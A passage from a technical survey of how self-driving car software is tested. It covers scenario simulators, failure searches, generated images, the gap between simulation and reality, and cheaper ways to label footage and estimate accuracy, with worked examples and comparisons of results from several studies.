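*Playing for Data* (2016) applied a version of this idea to the commercial game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The researchers had no access to the game's own list of objects, so they recorded the commands it sent to the graphics card and used them to group pixels that came from the same shape and surface texture. A person labelled each group once, and software copied the label to other images in which the group appeared. Labelling 25,000 images took 49 hours, or about 7 seconds per image, compared with 60 minutes per image for CamVid and 90 minutes for Cityscapes. At the Cityscapes rate, the same images would have taken 37,500 hours. Testers who can read a simulator's list of objects don't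 need to do this manual labelling.

But the list doesn't include the right way to drive. Ul Haq and colleagues used their simulator to compute steering angles from the shape of the road, which works for staying in a lane. In traffic there are usually many acceptable paths, so testers mostly let the system drive and check the outcome against a rule such as "no collision".

### From a description of scenes to a list of failures

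*Scenic* (Fremont, 2018) introduced a programming language for describing a whole range of scenes at once, so that a tester doesn't have to spend a long time placing every car by hand. The tester assigns probability distributions to some features, such as the gap between two cars, and adds constraints that the scene has to satisfy. A program of about 20 lines describes bumper-to-bumper traffic and produces a different traffic jam each time it runs. A later version, *Scenic* (2020), can also describe how the cars and pedestrians behave over time.

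Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used Scenic to test a real self-driving car's software. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. The procedure was:

1. They scanned a test track in California with lidar and cameras, and built a 3D copy of it in a simulator.
2. They wrote a Scenic program in which three things vary: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far she walks before hesitating, and how long she hesitates.
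3. They wrote a safety rule that software can check against the record of a run.
4. A tool called VerifAI picked values for the three quantities, and the simulator ran the car's full driving software in the resulting scene.
5. VerifAI scored the run by how far it was from breaking the rule, and saved the values in a table of safe runs or a table of failures.

If the rule is that the car must stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian, a run where the closest distance is 3.5 metres scores +1.5, and a run where it is 1.2 metres scores −0.8. Nobody has to specify the correct steering angle at any moment.

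A rule like this can be too easy to satisfy. A car that never moves won't hit anybody, so it would pass a test that checks only for collisions. Many tools therefore also count getting stuck or not reaching the destination as a failure.

### Single frames and interactive tests

In an interactive, or closed-loop, test, the simulator moves a simulated car according to the network's output and then draws what the camera would see from the new position. Small steering errors can then add up, which can't happen with a fixed set of labelled images because the network's output doesn't affect the next image.

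Interactive tests are slow, taking up to 20 or 30 minutes per scenario in Ul Haq and colleagues' simulator. To see whether faster single-frame tests could replace some of them, the researchers tested three Udacity networks both ways in 90 scenarios. An interactive run failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. A single-frame test failed if the average steering error reached 2.5 degrees, because a car 2.5 degrees off course at 30 kilometres an hour moves a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds.

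They also compared the networks' errors on 92 pairs of real and simulated image sequences with similar steering angles:

| Network | Pairs with a similar error on real and simulated images | Scenarios where single-frame and interactive tests disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 95.6% | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 66.3% | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 96.7% | 60.0% |

The percentages in the last column correspond to 152 disagreements. In 150 of them, the network passed the single-frame test but drove badly. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1 degree in every frame, but the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane.

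Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, in which the single-frame result could be trusted. The best they found predicted agreement between the single-frame and interactive tests only 71% of the time. So a single-frame test can't replace an interactive one for a network that steers. It can still save time, because a network that fails it will almost certainly fail the interactive test too.

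### Searching for failures

If one scene in a thousand causes a crash, a tester who samples at random will spend most of the simulator's time on uneventful drives. A search instead uses near misses to decide what to try next. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a search to test the planning software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. It starts with a driving task, such as turning right at traffic lights, and adds another vehicle. It then makes several variants of that vehicle's behaviour, runs them, scores each by how close it came to a failure, and makes new variants of the highest-scoring ones.

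SafePlanner found 520 cases of hazardous behaviour in 20,635 tests. Sorting these by Apollo's internal messages and the simulator's records left 156 distinct cases, which the researchers manually traced to 15 root causes. That is an average of about 35 reported cases per root cause. The researchers patched four of the 15 faults and the resulting problems disappeared, which is strong evidence that the diagnoses were right.

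Apollo's planner is largely conventional code, so code coverage is a meaningful measure for it, and the tests reached 63% of its decision branches. The results therefore show how well the search works on a driving system, but don't directly measure how many learned rules the search would exercise in a neural network.

### Saving time with a cheaper simulator

A detailed simulator renders camera or lidar data and models the car's physics. A simpler, faster one gives the driving system the true position of every obstacle instead of sensor data, and moves the car by a basic formula. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep most of the simple simulator's speed without relying on it where it is likely to be wrong.

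They first ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator and recorded whether the verdicts matched. They then trained a small model to predict from a scenario's settings, such as the speeds of the car and a pedestrian, whether the two simulators would agree. The search makes new scenarios by combining and altering the settings of the most dangerous ones found so far. A scenario runs in the simulator that needs less computation only if the model's confidence in agreement is above 0.8.

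Each method had the same time budget of 2.5 to 6 hours, depending on the scenario, and six runs. These are the average numbers of failures per run, counting only those that the detailed simulator confirmed:

| Method | Pedestrian ahead | Car cutting in | Motorway lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Detailed simulator, skipping runs whose result a model predicts | 164 | 88 | 37 |
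| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

Overall, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. Little of this increase came from running more tests. In the cutting-in scenario, SimFusion ran 305 tests in total and the detailed simulator alone ran 320, but 58% of SimFusion's tests were failures, compared with 40% of the detailed simulator's.

Sorokin and colleagues credit the learned model for the gain, but most of the improvement in the motorway scenario seems to come from simply mixing the simulators. SimFusion outperformed a version that chose simulators at random by only 17% for one driving system and 22% for the other. That implies random switching would have found about 36 failures per run in the motorway scenario, more than twice the 16 from the detailed simulator alone.

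The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, mainly because most drives were safe in both. They rarely agreed about failures. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both, which is 4% to 7% of those that failed in at least one. (The paper is inconsistent about the rest. Its text has the cheap simulator mostly missing failures, while its detailed rates imply that false alarms were more common.)

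When the researchers reran a sample of the scenarios that SimFusion had passed only in the simulator that needs less compute, 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in the motorway one. This matters little to a developer who wants a list of faults to fix, but those passes can't be counted as evidence that a car is safe.

### Variations on a known failure

After a developer fixes a fault, rerunning the one scene that exposed it is a weak check, because the fix may work only in that scene. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to create variations of the scene. The model reads the record of a failure and proposes a cause, for example that another vehicle blocked the car's route and the car didn't slow down in time. It then suggests scenes with different weather, routes or traffic that should keep the same cause. Fixed rules turn each suggestion into exact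 coordinates, the simulator runs it, and people check the result. The method doesn't in itself save simulator time.

One study started from 30 failures of Autoware, an open-source driving system, and had six language models make 360 variants. Among the 180 that people reviewed in full, 94 led to some failure, but only 65 clearly had the same cause as the original. When the same models received only a summary of the scene and the type of failure, 53 of 180 variants had the right cause. In one of these comparison variants, the failure changed from a collision to a car running a red light. The difference between 65 and 53 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.104). With borderline cases included, the counts were 99 and 80, a difference less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.011).

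The project also provides a rare check on verdicts recorded by a program. The original failures came from an automatic tool that flagged 169 of 1,000 runs. People who reviewed the 169 disagreed with the recorded type of failure in 13 and were uncertain about 19. Even if a simulator records positions exactly, the code that turns them into a label such as "ran a red light" can have faults.

### Pictures made to order

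Image generators can produce far more varied streets than most simulators, and a tester only has to describe what should be in them. But the description is not a reliable label, because the picture may not match it. When a simulator places a car 8 metres ahead and draws it, the distance is 8 metres, whereas an image generator given the description "a car 8 metres ahead" may draw one at 15 metres, or none.

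*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this goes wrong. It tested a driving network against written requirements based on Virginia's driving code. Each requirement has a condition and a consequence, as in "if a red or yellow light controls the car's lane, decelerate". For each requirement, the method selects training images that meet the condition, using the simulator's record of what each image contains. It then fine-tunes an image generator called Flux on those images, generates new ones, and checks whether the network's output matches the consequence. SeFaR later used some of the same requirements with edited images.

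Across the seven driving requirements, an average of 82.3% of the generated images met the condition, with averages for individual requirements ranging from 65% to 97%. Automatic classifiers judged the images, and they wrongly rejected about 5% of held-out images that met the condition, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

An average of 82% can hide serious problems with one requirement, as it did with the rule that the network should accelerate if the light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. The network failed 11.3% of the tests of this rule. Mozumder and colleagues looked at 30 of the failures, and every picture had a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate. They traced the problem to images with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead, which they had used to fine-tune the image generator. After they removed these images and fine-tuned the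 generator again, only one of 1,000 tests failed, and that picture didn't meet the rule's condition either.

The paper's summary puts false positives below 11.5% for every requirement. That sounds reassuring, but it is a share of all tests:

false positives = share of tests that fail × share of those failures with a wrong picture

For the green-light rule this is 11.3% × 100% = 11.3%. A developer who investigated those failures would have wasted time on all of them.

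For the red-light rule, however, most of the failing pictures matched the request, and the requirement was too crude. They showed a red light, but it was a long way down the road, where a driver wouldn't necessarily brake yet. Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding a distance to the requirement, such as "within 25 metres".

Companies that develop self-driving cars have moved from generating single images to generating video. In March 2025 the British company Wayve presented GAIA-2, which generates matching video for several cameras from a specification of the car's motion, the other road users, the road and the surroundings. In June 2025 NVIDIA presented Cosmos-Drive-Dreams, which generates driving video from road maps and boxes, mainly for use as training data. In February 2026 Waymo announced its World Model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera images and lidar data,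 and engineers can control it through the car's actions, the scene's layout or text.

For testing, a layout is more useful than text. If the video follows a set of boxes, the boxes can serve as labels, as long as the model has drawn one car in each box and no others. Somebody has to check this. The green-light example suggests checking the test failures first, because a picture that doesn't match its description is likely to be among them.

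### Do simulated failures happen on real roads?

The gap between simulation and reality may cause false alarms, or it may give a tester false confidence because the simulator leaves out whatever makes the real car fail. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this gap. Three quarters of them proposed ways to reduce it. Only 61 measured more than one kind of difference, such as how realistic the sensor data were and how the car behaved. According to the review, even measuring several kinds doesn't reveal which differences change a test's verdict.

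An experiment with a small model car gives unusually clear evidence on that question. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built indoor tracks with obstacles and a matching simulation. One driving system was an end-to-end network trained on real camera images. The other was modular, and detected obstacles with a depth sensor before planning a path. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives and software adds simulated objects to its real sensor data. On an easy course nothing failed. The harder tests went as follows:

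| Test | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures of the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end network, difficult course | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, difficult course | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

So the simulator overstated the risk of failure in one test and understated it in two. The numbers are small. If the modular system were equally likely to fail in simulation and on the real car, all four failures would still happen on the real car about 4% of the time. But two further tests help to locate the cause. When the real car drove with fully simulated images, the end-to-end network still failed every time on the difficult course, so the problem was the simulated images, not the simulated physics. When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it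 never failed in simulation or on the real track.

The simulated car travelled 30% too far in an acceleration test, and its left turns were 45% too tight, but these physics errors apparently mattered less than the sensor data. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of companies that test driving systems, is consistent with this. Practitioners said that a simulator may be adequate for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception, because lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are difficult to reproduce.

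Simulation did rather better with a full-size car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues repeated selected runs of their hesitating pedestrian on a test track, with a dummy in her place. The car was unsafe on the track in 62.5% of the tests that had been unsafe in simulation, and in one it hit the dummy. It stayed safe in 93.3% of the tests that had been safe. These percentages probably represent about 5 of 8 runs and 14 of 15, all at one junction that the simulator was built to copy. The results suggest that simulation is a good way to choose which tests to run on an expensive track, but they are too limited to show that 93% of simulated passes would hold on the road in general.

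### Failures that vanish on a rerun

Some simulated failures don't recur even in the same simulator. Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the software. One cause is that programs running in parallel may finish in a different order each time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also lists varying computing times and message delays between components as causes. A steering command that arrives a few milliseconds late puts the car in a slightly different place, which changes the next image.

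Estimates of how common flaky tests are vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and discarded them. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the scenarios in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, were potentially flaky.

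I think discarding such tests is a mistake when the car is close to its limits. The modular system in the model-car experiment failed in four of eight real drives on the same course, so a fault that appears only sometimes can still be real. If a failure occurs in 30% of runs, a single rerun will miss it 70% of the time, and five reruns will all miss it 17% of the time (0.7⁵). It is better to repeat the test and report how often it fails.

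Another remedy is to run each test in two simulators and give priority to results on which they agree. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes one such framework, called digital siblings. This approach has the same weakness as comparing networks, since the two simulators may share an unrealistic simplification. It can also discard good evidence. In the SimFusion experiments, keeping only the failures common to both simulators would have lost most of those found by the detailed one.

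### Scenes that the generator can't make

In Fremont, Kim and colleagues' scenario, the pedestrian always walks in a straight line at 1 metre per second, so a tester who samples thousands of runs will never get a child running after a ball. Ul Haq and colleagues' 90 scenarios covered every pair of values, but only for the 32 attributes they had listed.

The available maps also limit what a simulator can test. Apollo's planner allows 80 transitions between traffic situations, but SafePlanner could test only some of them, partly because the simulator's maps lacked the necessary annotations. SafePlanner also left out yield signs and parking.

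RBT4DNN fine-tunes its image generator on existing images that meet each condition, so it can't be used for a condition that no image in the collection meets. All its driving images came from one simulated town, and the mix of features in the generated pictures closely followed the mix in those images. Without fine-tuning, Flux could draw a wider range of streets, but it also produced cars driving the wrong way and views from the wrong camera height. A tester who asks for something rare, such as a flooded level crossing, will probably get a picture, but may have no real recordings to compare it with.

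## How can real footage be labelled with less human work?

Cars in daily use record far more footage than anyone could label by hand. The footage shows real streets, so unrealistic images aren't a problem, but it lacks the boxes and outlines that most perception tests need. Auto-labelling uses a model to draw them, while test selection has people draw them on a small number of frames that seem worth the effort. Machine labels can contain the same mistakes that the network under test makes, and choosing frames because the network will probably fail on them gives a misleading accuracy figure. In both cases, testers can correct the average accuracy estimate if people label some frames sampled with known probabilities.

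### Advantages of labelling after the drive

The network in a car has a fraction of a second for each image and can use only what the sensors have recorded so far. A labelling model runs later, on more powerful computers. It can spend minutes on a scene, use later frames, and draw on sensors that the network under test doesn't have.

If a cyclist disappears behind a lorry and comes out three seconds later, the car's network has to extrapolate her position from her earlier movement, while a labelling model can interpolate between the two sightings. *BeyondSight* (2026), which generates labels for hidden objects in nuScenes, reports an average position error of 0.24 metres for interpolated labels and 0.56 metres for extrapolated ones. Some of that difference may come from how long the objects stayed hidden, since the error averaged 0.14 metres in the first two seconds and 1.11 metres after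 four to six seconds. Only about a tenth of the generated labels were interpolated, presumably because many objects never came back into view.

Roadside sensors can also help with labelling, since they may detect a cyclist whom a lorry hides from the car. *When the City Teaches the Car* (2026), a feasibility study, trains roadside detectors without human labels and then uses them to supply labels to passing cars. Detectors trained this way reached an average precision of 82.7% for vehicles, against an upper bound of 91.0%. Combining the roadside labels with labels from the car's own sensors added about 10 points over either source alone, which suggests that the two sources miss different vehicles.

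### A dollar's worth of labels

Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) estimated the savings from auto-labelling in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*. They work mostly at Voxel51, which makes software for managing image data. They labelled images with Grounding DINO and two similar detectors that work from text prompts. One of these, YOLO-World, labelled the training images of four datasets in 1.27 hours on a single graphics processor, for $1.18 in rental costs. People had labelled 3.4 million objects in the same images. Drawing that many boxes by hand would take 6,703 hours at 7 seconds per box, and an annotation service would charge about $124,000 at 3.6 cents per box.

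Seven seconds is at the low end of published times, so the real saving in hours could be larger. But the comparison leaves out any time spent checking the result, as well as the work of finding good settings, for which Griffin and colleagues compared 169 sets of labels.

The labels were poor on BDD, one of the four datasets, which consists entirely of driving images. The table compares these labels with the human labels, counting a box as a match if it has the right class and an IoU above 0.5. The confidence threshold is the minimum confidence at which the model draws a box.

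| Labelling model and confidence threshold | Boxes drawn | Boxes that match a human label | Human-labelled objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World, 0.2 | 401,485 | 80% | 25% |
| YOLO-World, 0.8 | 21,053 | 94% | 1.5% |
| Grounding DINO, 0.2 | 1,381,568 | 48% | 51% |

The cost estimate is for the settings in the top row, which leave three quarters of the objects unlabelled. A perfect network, whose boxes match the human ones exactly, would appear to miss 20% of all objects when scored against these machine labels, and 75% of its detections would count as false alarms. Raising the threshold makes the boxes more reliable but leaves almost all objects unlabelled.

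Griffin and colleagues meant the labels for training, where they were more useful. A small detector trained on the best machine labels for BDD scored 29.8, compared with 43.4 for one trained on human labels. Results were poor for rare classes, and detectors trained on YOLO-World's labels scored zero for motorcycles and for riders, compared with 32 and 31 with human labels. They suspect that "rider" is too vague a prompt and that a better description would help. A tester who relied on such labels could not tell how well a network detects motorcyclists.

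### Completing objects that the laser only partly sees

*AmodalBox*, from November 2026, shows how much more work a labelling system can put into each object. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AmodalBox*, start from the problem that a lidar hits only the side of a car that faces it. A box fitted around those points is usually too small. Their system instead generates the missing part:

1. A detector and a tracker outline the object in the camera images, and software collects the laser points inside each outline.
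2. A generative model turns the image with the largest outline into a complete 3D shape.
3. Software draws this shape, matches the drawing with the real picture pixel by pixel, and pairs each laser point with a point on the shape.
4. It finds the size, direction and position that bring the pairs closest together.
5. It fits a box around the whole shape.

The fourth step looks for values that satisfy

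laser point ≈ s × R × (point on the shape) + t

as closely as possible, where s is the size, R a rotation about the vertical axis and t the position. For a parked car, the system combines laser points from every frame in which the car appears. For a moving one, it works out the size once and then updates only the direction and position, so that the box doesn't grow and shrink from frame to frame. Labelling the 700 nuScenes training scenes took 50 hours on four powerful processors, or about four minutes per scene.

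A detector trained on these labels scored 42.8 on scenes that people had labelled, compared with 28.7 for the same detector trained on labels from an earlier automatic method, OV-SCAN. That is a big improvement for training, but for testing it matters more how well the boxes themselves match human ones. On the Waymo Open Dataset, the average precision for vehicles was 42.2 when a match required an IoU of at least 0.5, but 9.2 when it required 0.7. For pedestrians, it was 27.0 at an IoU of 0.3 and 1.7 at 0.5. Human boxes aren't exact either, but that can hardly explain scores this low.

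Pedestrians are difficult mainly because so few laser pulses hit them. In nuScenes, 79% of pedestrians have at most 15 laser points. AmodalBox found 96% to 99% of those with more than 15. Lee and colleagues also report false objects from reflections in glass, and bad alignment in poor weather. The network under test is also most likely to fail on distant pedestrians and in bad weather, so a tester can't simply drop those cases.

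### Asking people about the doubtful objects

A tester can have people check a few machine labels and spread their answers to similar cases. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation* (Klees, Heller and Rottmann, October 2026) describes such a method. Grounding DINO proposes boxes for the whole dataset, and its internal description of each box determines which boxes are similar. When a person says that a box contains a cyclist, or nothing of interest, software passes part of that answer on to similar boxes. A box might end up labelled 70% cyclist, 20% pedestrian and 10% background. The software also tracks how much human information has reached each box.

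A box can be doubtful because its probabilities are evenly split, or because no one has yet answered a question about a similar box. In a test on COCO's everyday photographs, asking about a mixture of both kinds gave the best average precision. Asking only about evenly split boxes worked less well, since people often disagree about those too. Klees and colleagues simulated the answers by drawing from votes that Penquitt and colleagues had collected, so the experiment doesn't show how long the checking would take.

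On COCO, a detector trained with labels for 1% of the images scored 40.5, compared with 40.9 when all of them were labelled. The gap was larger on the driving datasets, even with 10% of the images labelled. The same type of detector scored 27.9 on Cityscapes, compared with 33.7 for full human labelling, and 32.6 on KITTI, compared with 65.7.

The KITTI result reversed when Klees and colleagues scored the detectors on the newer, more complete labels. Detectors trained on machine labels did better than those trained on the original human labels, and the score of one detector trained on the original labels fell from 78 to 22. The machine labels had looked bad on KITTI mostly because the original human labels leave out so many distant cars. On Cityscapes, human labels remained better either way.

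People can correct only the boxes they see, though. With its usual settings, Grounding DINO found 61.4% of the labelled objects in COCO. Adding the boxes of two other general detectors, YOLO-World and OWL-ViT, raised this to only 61.5%. The three models evidently miss almost the same objects, at least at that level of confidence. Asking people to check doubtful boxes won't reveal an object that has no box, so somebody has to search some whole images from scratch.

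### When the labels contain the network's own mistakes

Missing labels do the most harm to a test when the network under test misses the same objects. Suppose 10,000 cyclists appear in footage recorded at night. The network misses 600 of them, or 6%, and the labelling model misses 500. The measured result depends on how many cyclists both models miss:

| Missed by both | Misses that the test counts | Labelled cyclists | Measured miss rate |
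|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (independent errors) | 570 | 9,500 | 6.0% |
| 400 | 200 | 9,500 | 2.1% |
| 500 | 100 | 9,500 | 1.1% |

If the errors are independent, the measured rate is still right, even though the labels are missing 500 cyclists. If most of the errors coincide, the network appears several times as good as it is. A better network that found all 10,000 cyclists would have 500 correct detections counted as false alarms.

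The labelling model and the smaller network in the car probably share errors. Developers often train the smaller network on the labelling model's output, so it learns the same omissions. Even when they don't, both models may have trained on similar images, and separately trained object detectors make many of the same mistakes.

*False Confidence* (2026) measured how this affects test results, though with medical scans of the neck rather than driving footage. A model outlined the vertebrae in 76 images, and the researchers scored those same outlines against both expert labels and labels from another model. Both models had trained partly on the same expert labels. The researchers ran 63 statistical tests for differences in performance between groups of patients. None was significant with the expert labels, but 11 were with the machine labels, all of them between age groups. The paper attributes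 this to errors that the two models share, which also make the tested model's scores too high.

A driving team can measure the overlap in its own data by having people label a random sample of frames, then counting how many of the network's mistakes the machine labels repeat. In the middle row of the table, that would be 400 of 600, or two thirds. To reduce the overlap, the team can give the labelling model information that the network doesn't have. Laser points, later frames and roadside sensors should help more than a larger model that uses the same camera image, although even with all three, the labelling model may miss a distant pedestrian in fog.

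### Scores for choosing frames

If people are going to label only 1,000 of 100,000 frames, they might as well label those where a mistake is likely. Many methods estimate this from the network's own uncertainty. DeepGini, a score from 2020, uses the probabilities that a classifier gives to each class:

DeepGini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_k²)

This is the chance that two answers drawn at random with those probabilities would differ. It is zero when the network is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely.

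Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, object that scores of this kind use only the final layer and ignore what happens inside the network. Surprise adequacy, mentioned earlier as a coverage measure, does look inside, because it compares an input's neuron outputs with those of the training data. One version uses the Mahalanobis distance:

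surprise = √( (a − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − μ) )

Here a is the list of neuron outputs for the new input, μ is their average over the training data for the same class, and S is the matrix of the neurons' variances and covariances. If the neurons vary independently, the formula divides each neuron's difference from its average by its standard deviation, squares and adds the results, and takes the square root.

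Suppose a network sorts vehicles into cars, lorries and buses. In training pictures of cars, one neuron averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another averages 10 with a standard deviation of 5. The network calls all three of these pictures a car:

| Picture | Probabilities (car, lorry, bus) | DeepGini | Neuron outputs | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.04 | 4.5 and 10 | 1.0 |
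| Car half hidden by a tree | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.54 | 4 and 15 | 1.0 |
| Hay wagon | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.06 | 5.5 and 15 | 3.2 |

DeepGini selects the half-hidden car, which the network got right, but not the hay wagon, because the network is confident about it. Surprise does select the hay wagon. Neither score would flag a confident mistake on a picture that resembles the training data.

### The Hyundai experiment

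In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Ju and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce labelling costs at the car maker Hyundai for a network that assigns a class to every pixel. Hyundai kept its labelling costs secret, so the researchers used Google's prices at the time. With three workers per image, they estimated that labelling every frame would cost $300 to $600 per second of video.

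They computed the surprise of 2,186 test images that already had human labels and compared it with the network's score on each image. More surprising images tended to have lower scores, with correlations between −0.46 and −0.72 for lanes, road markings, road and vehicles. The most surprising images showed complicated shadows, several vehicles or strong headlights at night, while the least surprising mostly showed empty road.

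They then calculated the effect of leaving the least surprising images unlabelled and accepting the network's output for them as correct. When half the images were skipped, fewer than 5% of the skipped images had an IoU below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markings. This result is the basis for the claim that the method can save up to 50% of the labelling cost with negligible inaccuracy.

Whether the inaccuracy is negligible depends on the purpose. An IoU of 0.5 is a low bar, since the marked area can be twice as large as the vehicle. With 40% of the images skipped, the real vehicle IoU on those images averaged about 0.9, but the method counts it as 1. That adds

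0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04

or 4 points to the overall score, which could easily exceed the difference between two good networks. The skipped images also include any mistakes the network makes in familiar surroundings. The method is a sensible way to decide what to label next, but the skipped images shouldn't go into the final score as if they were perfect.

### Fifteen ways of choosing

A much larger comparison, *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026), tested how well 15 selection methods serve different goals. It used handwritten digits, film reviews, Android apps and Udacity's driving images. In 17 of the 30 settings, half the inputs differed from the original data, for example through blur, adversarial changes, newer apps or a different mix of answers. For Udacity, the different mix meant far more sharp bends. Each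 method chose 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs, an average of 125.

One of the digit classifiers was right on 98.68% of 10,000 images, so it made 132 mistakes in all. The table shows the average results for three methods, including DSA, a version of surprise that compares an input's distance from training examples of its own class with its distance from those of other classes:

| Method | Mistakes among the chosen inputs | Error in the estimated accuracy |
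|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1 | 1.3 points |
| DeepGini | 51 | 40.6 points |
| DSA | 60 | 50.6 points |

Labelling about 125 inputs selected by DSA revealed almost half of the classifier's mistakes. The classifier was wrong on about half of these inputs, so its accuracy on them is not a good estimate of its overall accuracy.

The pattern was similar elsewhere. Across the 22 settings with classifiers, DSA found 105 mistakes on average and DeepGini found 59. For estimating accuracy, random choice had the lowest average error (2.0 points), even compared with the four methods designed for that purpose. The rankings changed little from one kind of distribution shift to another.

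DSA's results on film reviews are almost too good. One network had misclassified 123 of the 125 reviews DSA chose. Since each review is either positive or negative, a developer who got the same result in real use could reverse the network's answers on the chosen reviews and be right 98% of the time. A tester wouldn't have the correct labels yet, so it would be worth checking that the calculation never used them.

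Those 123 mistakes also formed only two clusters of similar errors, whereas the 21 found by random choice formed four. DAT, which combines uncertain inputs of a familiar kind with random inputs of an unfamiliar kind, found only 35 mistakes, but they formed seven or eight clusters. Zhang and colleagues treat each cluster as a separate fault, so DAT would be a better choice here for a developer who wants to know what is wrong with the network.

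DeepGini and DSA don't work for steering angles, because a steering network has no class probabilities. Choosing inputs with high neuron coverage worked best on the Udacity images and found 66 mistakes on average, compared with about 38 for random choice. This result favours neuron coverage more than most earlier experiments did. But part of the advantage came from adversarial images, and random choice found more mistakes for one of the four networks tested on ordinary footage. The counts are averages over 11 tolerances from 0 to 25 degrees, and with a tolerance of zero practically every answer counts as a mistake.

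### Weighting the chosen frames

A biased choice of frames can still give an unbiased accuracy figure if the results are weighted. Suppose 90,000 of 100,000 frames are easy and the network fails on 1% of them, while the other 10,000 are hard and it fails on 21%. The overall error rate is 3%. A tester has people label 500 frames from each group and finds 5 mistakes in the easy ones and 105 in the hard ones. Pooling the two groups gives an error rate of 11%, nearly four times too high. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all the frames gives the correct 3%.

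Weighting each group by its share of the footage, as with the categories of scene discussed earlier, corrects this:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%

*Active Testing* (2021) applies this idea to individual inputs instead of groups. The tester draws inputs at random but gives the doubtful ones a higher chance, and then weights each result by how unlikely it was to be drawn. If the same input can come up more than once, the formula is:

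estimated error = (1/M) × Σ (error on input i) ÷ (N × qᵢ)

Here M is the number of labels, N is the number of inputs in the collection, and qᵢ is the chance of drawing input i each time. An input with five times the average chance counts a fifth as much. To avoid labelling the same input twice, researchers use a version with adjusted weights, the levelled unbiased risk estimator, which *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) also uses.

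Sampling from each group gives a more precise estimate for the same labelling work. In the example, 1,000 frames drawn purely at random would give a 95% margin of error of about 1.06 points, while 500 from each group give 0.86. Purely random sampling would need about 1,500 labelled frames to reach that smaller margin.

The correction works only if every input has some chance of being selected. If a tester takes the 1,000 frames with the highest DeepGini scores, the other frames have no chance, and no weighting can recover how the network performed on them. Zhang and colleagues calculated accuracy directly from the chosen inputs, without weights, which may have made some methods in their comparison look worse than they are. One of these methods, DeepEST, deliberately looks for mistakes while estimating accuracy, and its average error of 22.7 points on classifiers may be largely due to the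 missing weights.

Large weights can also make a single estimate unreliable. Suppose the selection score marks a frame as very safe, so it has a hundredth of the average chance of being labelled. If the frame is selected anyway and the network fails on it, that one mistake counts a hundred times. The estimate is still right on average over many repetitions, but any one result can be far off. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) avoids weights by training a separate model to predict the network's error on every input, including the unlabelled ones, and averaging the predictions, so the accuracy of the result depends on that model.

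### Correcting 100,000 machine labels with 1,000 human ones

Prediction-powered inference starts with machine labels for everything and uses human labels to measure how wrong they are. Suppose a frame counts as right if the network finds every pedestrian in it. According to the machine labels, the network is right in 97% of 100,000 frames. People then label a random 1,000 of them. On those 1,000 frames, the machine labels again give 97%, but the human labels give 94%. The machine labels are therefore 3 points too generous, and the corrected estimate is

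97% + (94% − 97%) = 94%

In this case, the human labels alone would have given the same answer. But suppose the 1,000 frames were slightly easier than average, and the machine labels gave 98% on them and the human labels 95%. The corrected estimate would still be 97 − 3 = 94%, while the human labels alone would give 95%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a general form, which here becomes:

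estimate = λ × M_rest + (H − λ × M_sample)

H is the accuracy measured with the human labels, M_sample is the accuracy measured with machine labels on the same frames, and M_rest is the accuracy measured with machine labels on all the other frames. The tester chooses λ, which sets how much the machine labels count. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the machine labels are biased, so shared blind spots no longer inflate the average estimate.

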